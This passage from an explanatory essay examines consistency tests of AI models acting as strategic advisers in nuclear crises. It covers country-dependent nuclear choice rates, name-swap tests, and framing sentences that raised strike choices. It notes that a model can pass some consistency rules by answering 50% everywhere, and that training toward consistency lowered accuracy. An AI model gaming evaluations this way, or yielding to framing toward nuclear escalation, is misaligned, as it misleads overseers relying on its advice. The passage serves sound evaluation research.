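Given the same scenario, the models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of responses when North Korea was the acting state and 10% when the United States was. GLM, a Chinese model, did so in 55% of responses for North Korea and just under 10% for Israel. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often for North Korea, and Claude did so most often for Pakistan.

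If the state's name were irrelevant, the arithmetic from the 70% and 50% example would apply. The rates for North Korea and the United States differ by more than 21 points, so at least one would be off by more than 10 points. Seven models would also have broken the same rule in the same direction, which would be good evidence that they share a fault.

Jensen and colleagues decline to call the differences bias. Some may be strategically appropriate, because nuclear states have different doctrines. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, so advice that suits Pakistan may not suit India. They argue that calling a difference bias requires a neutral reference point, which the benchmark lacks. Their caution is justified, because the seven models may all reproduce a caricature of North Korea, or they may all reflect a real difference between its position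 and that of the United States.

State B's tester can remove some of this uncertainty by using invented states. The tester writes a file about two countries, Alpha and Beta, that contains everything the adviser may rely on, then swaps the names throughout. The crisis is the same, so any systematic difference in the answers is an error. If the adviser puts the chance of an attack at 70% when Alpha moves its brigades and 40% when Beta does, at least one answer is off by 15 points or more. But this test cannot detect prejudice about a real country, because the adviser has never read anything about Alpha.

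### Deciding what is irrelevant

When a test uses real states, someone has to judge which changes to the question should not affect the answer, and strategists may disagree. During the Cuban missile crisis, the Kennedy administration called its naval blockade a "quarantine," partly because a blockade could count as an act of war. A tester who treated the two words as paraphrases would penalize an adviser for noticing the difference. The language of the question could also matter. A government that asks in Japanese may want an adviser that weighs nuclear use as Japanese officials would, in which case Claude's lower launch rate could be appropriate.

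The framing sentences in the benchmark raise the same problem. One version said that the state's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was under consideration. Adding this significantly raised the rate of nuclear choices for DeepSeek, GPT and GLM, by 4 to 8 points. A threat to the state's survival is new evidence and may justify a stronger response, but news that some officials favor a strike arguably does not justify one. Because both statements were added at once, the test cannot separate a reasonable reaction from suggestibility.

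Fluri and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not handle forecasts that affect what they predict. For example, if State B would reinforce the border in response to a forecast of attack, the chance of an attack depends on which forecast it receives. The tester should therefore state in every version of the question what State B will do in the meantime.

### Consistent and wrong

Philosophers and psychologists distinguish coherence, whether a person's judgments fit together, from correspondence, whether they fit the facts. Consistency tests measure only coherence. Suppose the file supports a 20% chance of attack, and both advisers give 70% for an attack and 30% for no attack. Both have badly misread the file, but each adviser's two answers add up to 100%. The error of +50 points on one answer cancels the error of −50 on the other, and the same will happen in any crisis where an adviser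 applies a false belief consistently.

Two advisers that both treat every large military exercise as cover for an attack may give the same alarming answer in every wording, option order and run. Such consistency is weak evidence that the answer is right. On the benchmark's proliferation questions, all eight models advised against acquiring nuclear weapons in at least 98.9% of responses. That may be excellent advice, but the responses would have been just as consistent if it had been wrong for some of the states.

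An adviser can also pass these tests without knowing anything. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who answers 50% to every question obeys several of their rules, including the one about opposites. Testing many different rules makes this harder. For example, answering 50% for an attack, 50% for a call-up of reserves and 50% for both breaks the multiplication rule unless an attack is certain once the reserves are called up.

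Developers who train models to pass these tests may weaken the tests further. Fluri and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to consider the opposite question before answering. This cut serious contradictions between its answers to opposite questions from 10.9% of pairs to 2.9%, but serious inconsistencies between its answers to paraphrased questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. Khanbayov and Kurban trained a chart-reading model on the answers it gave most often when the same data appeared in different chart styles. The training rewarded consistent answers, and the model's accuracy fell in all five runs.
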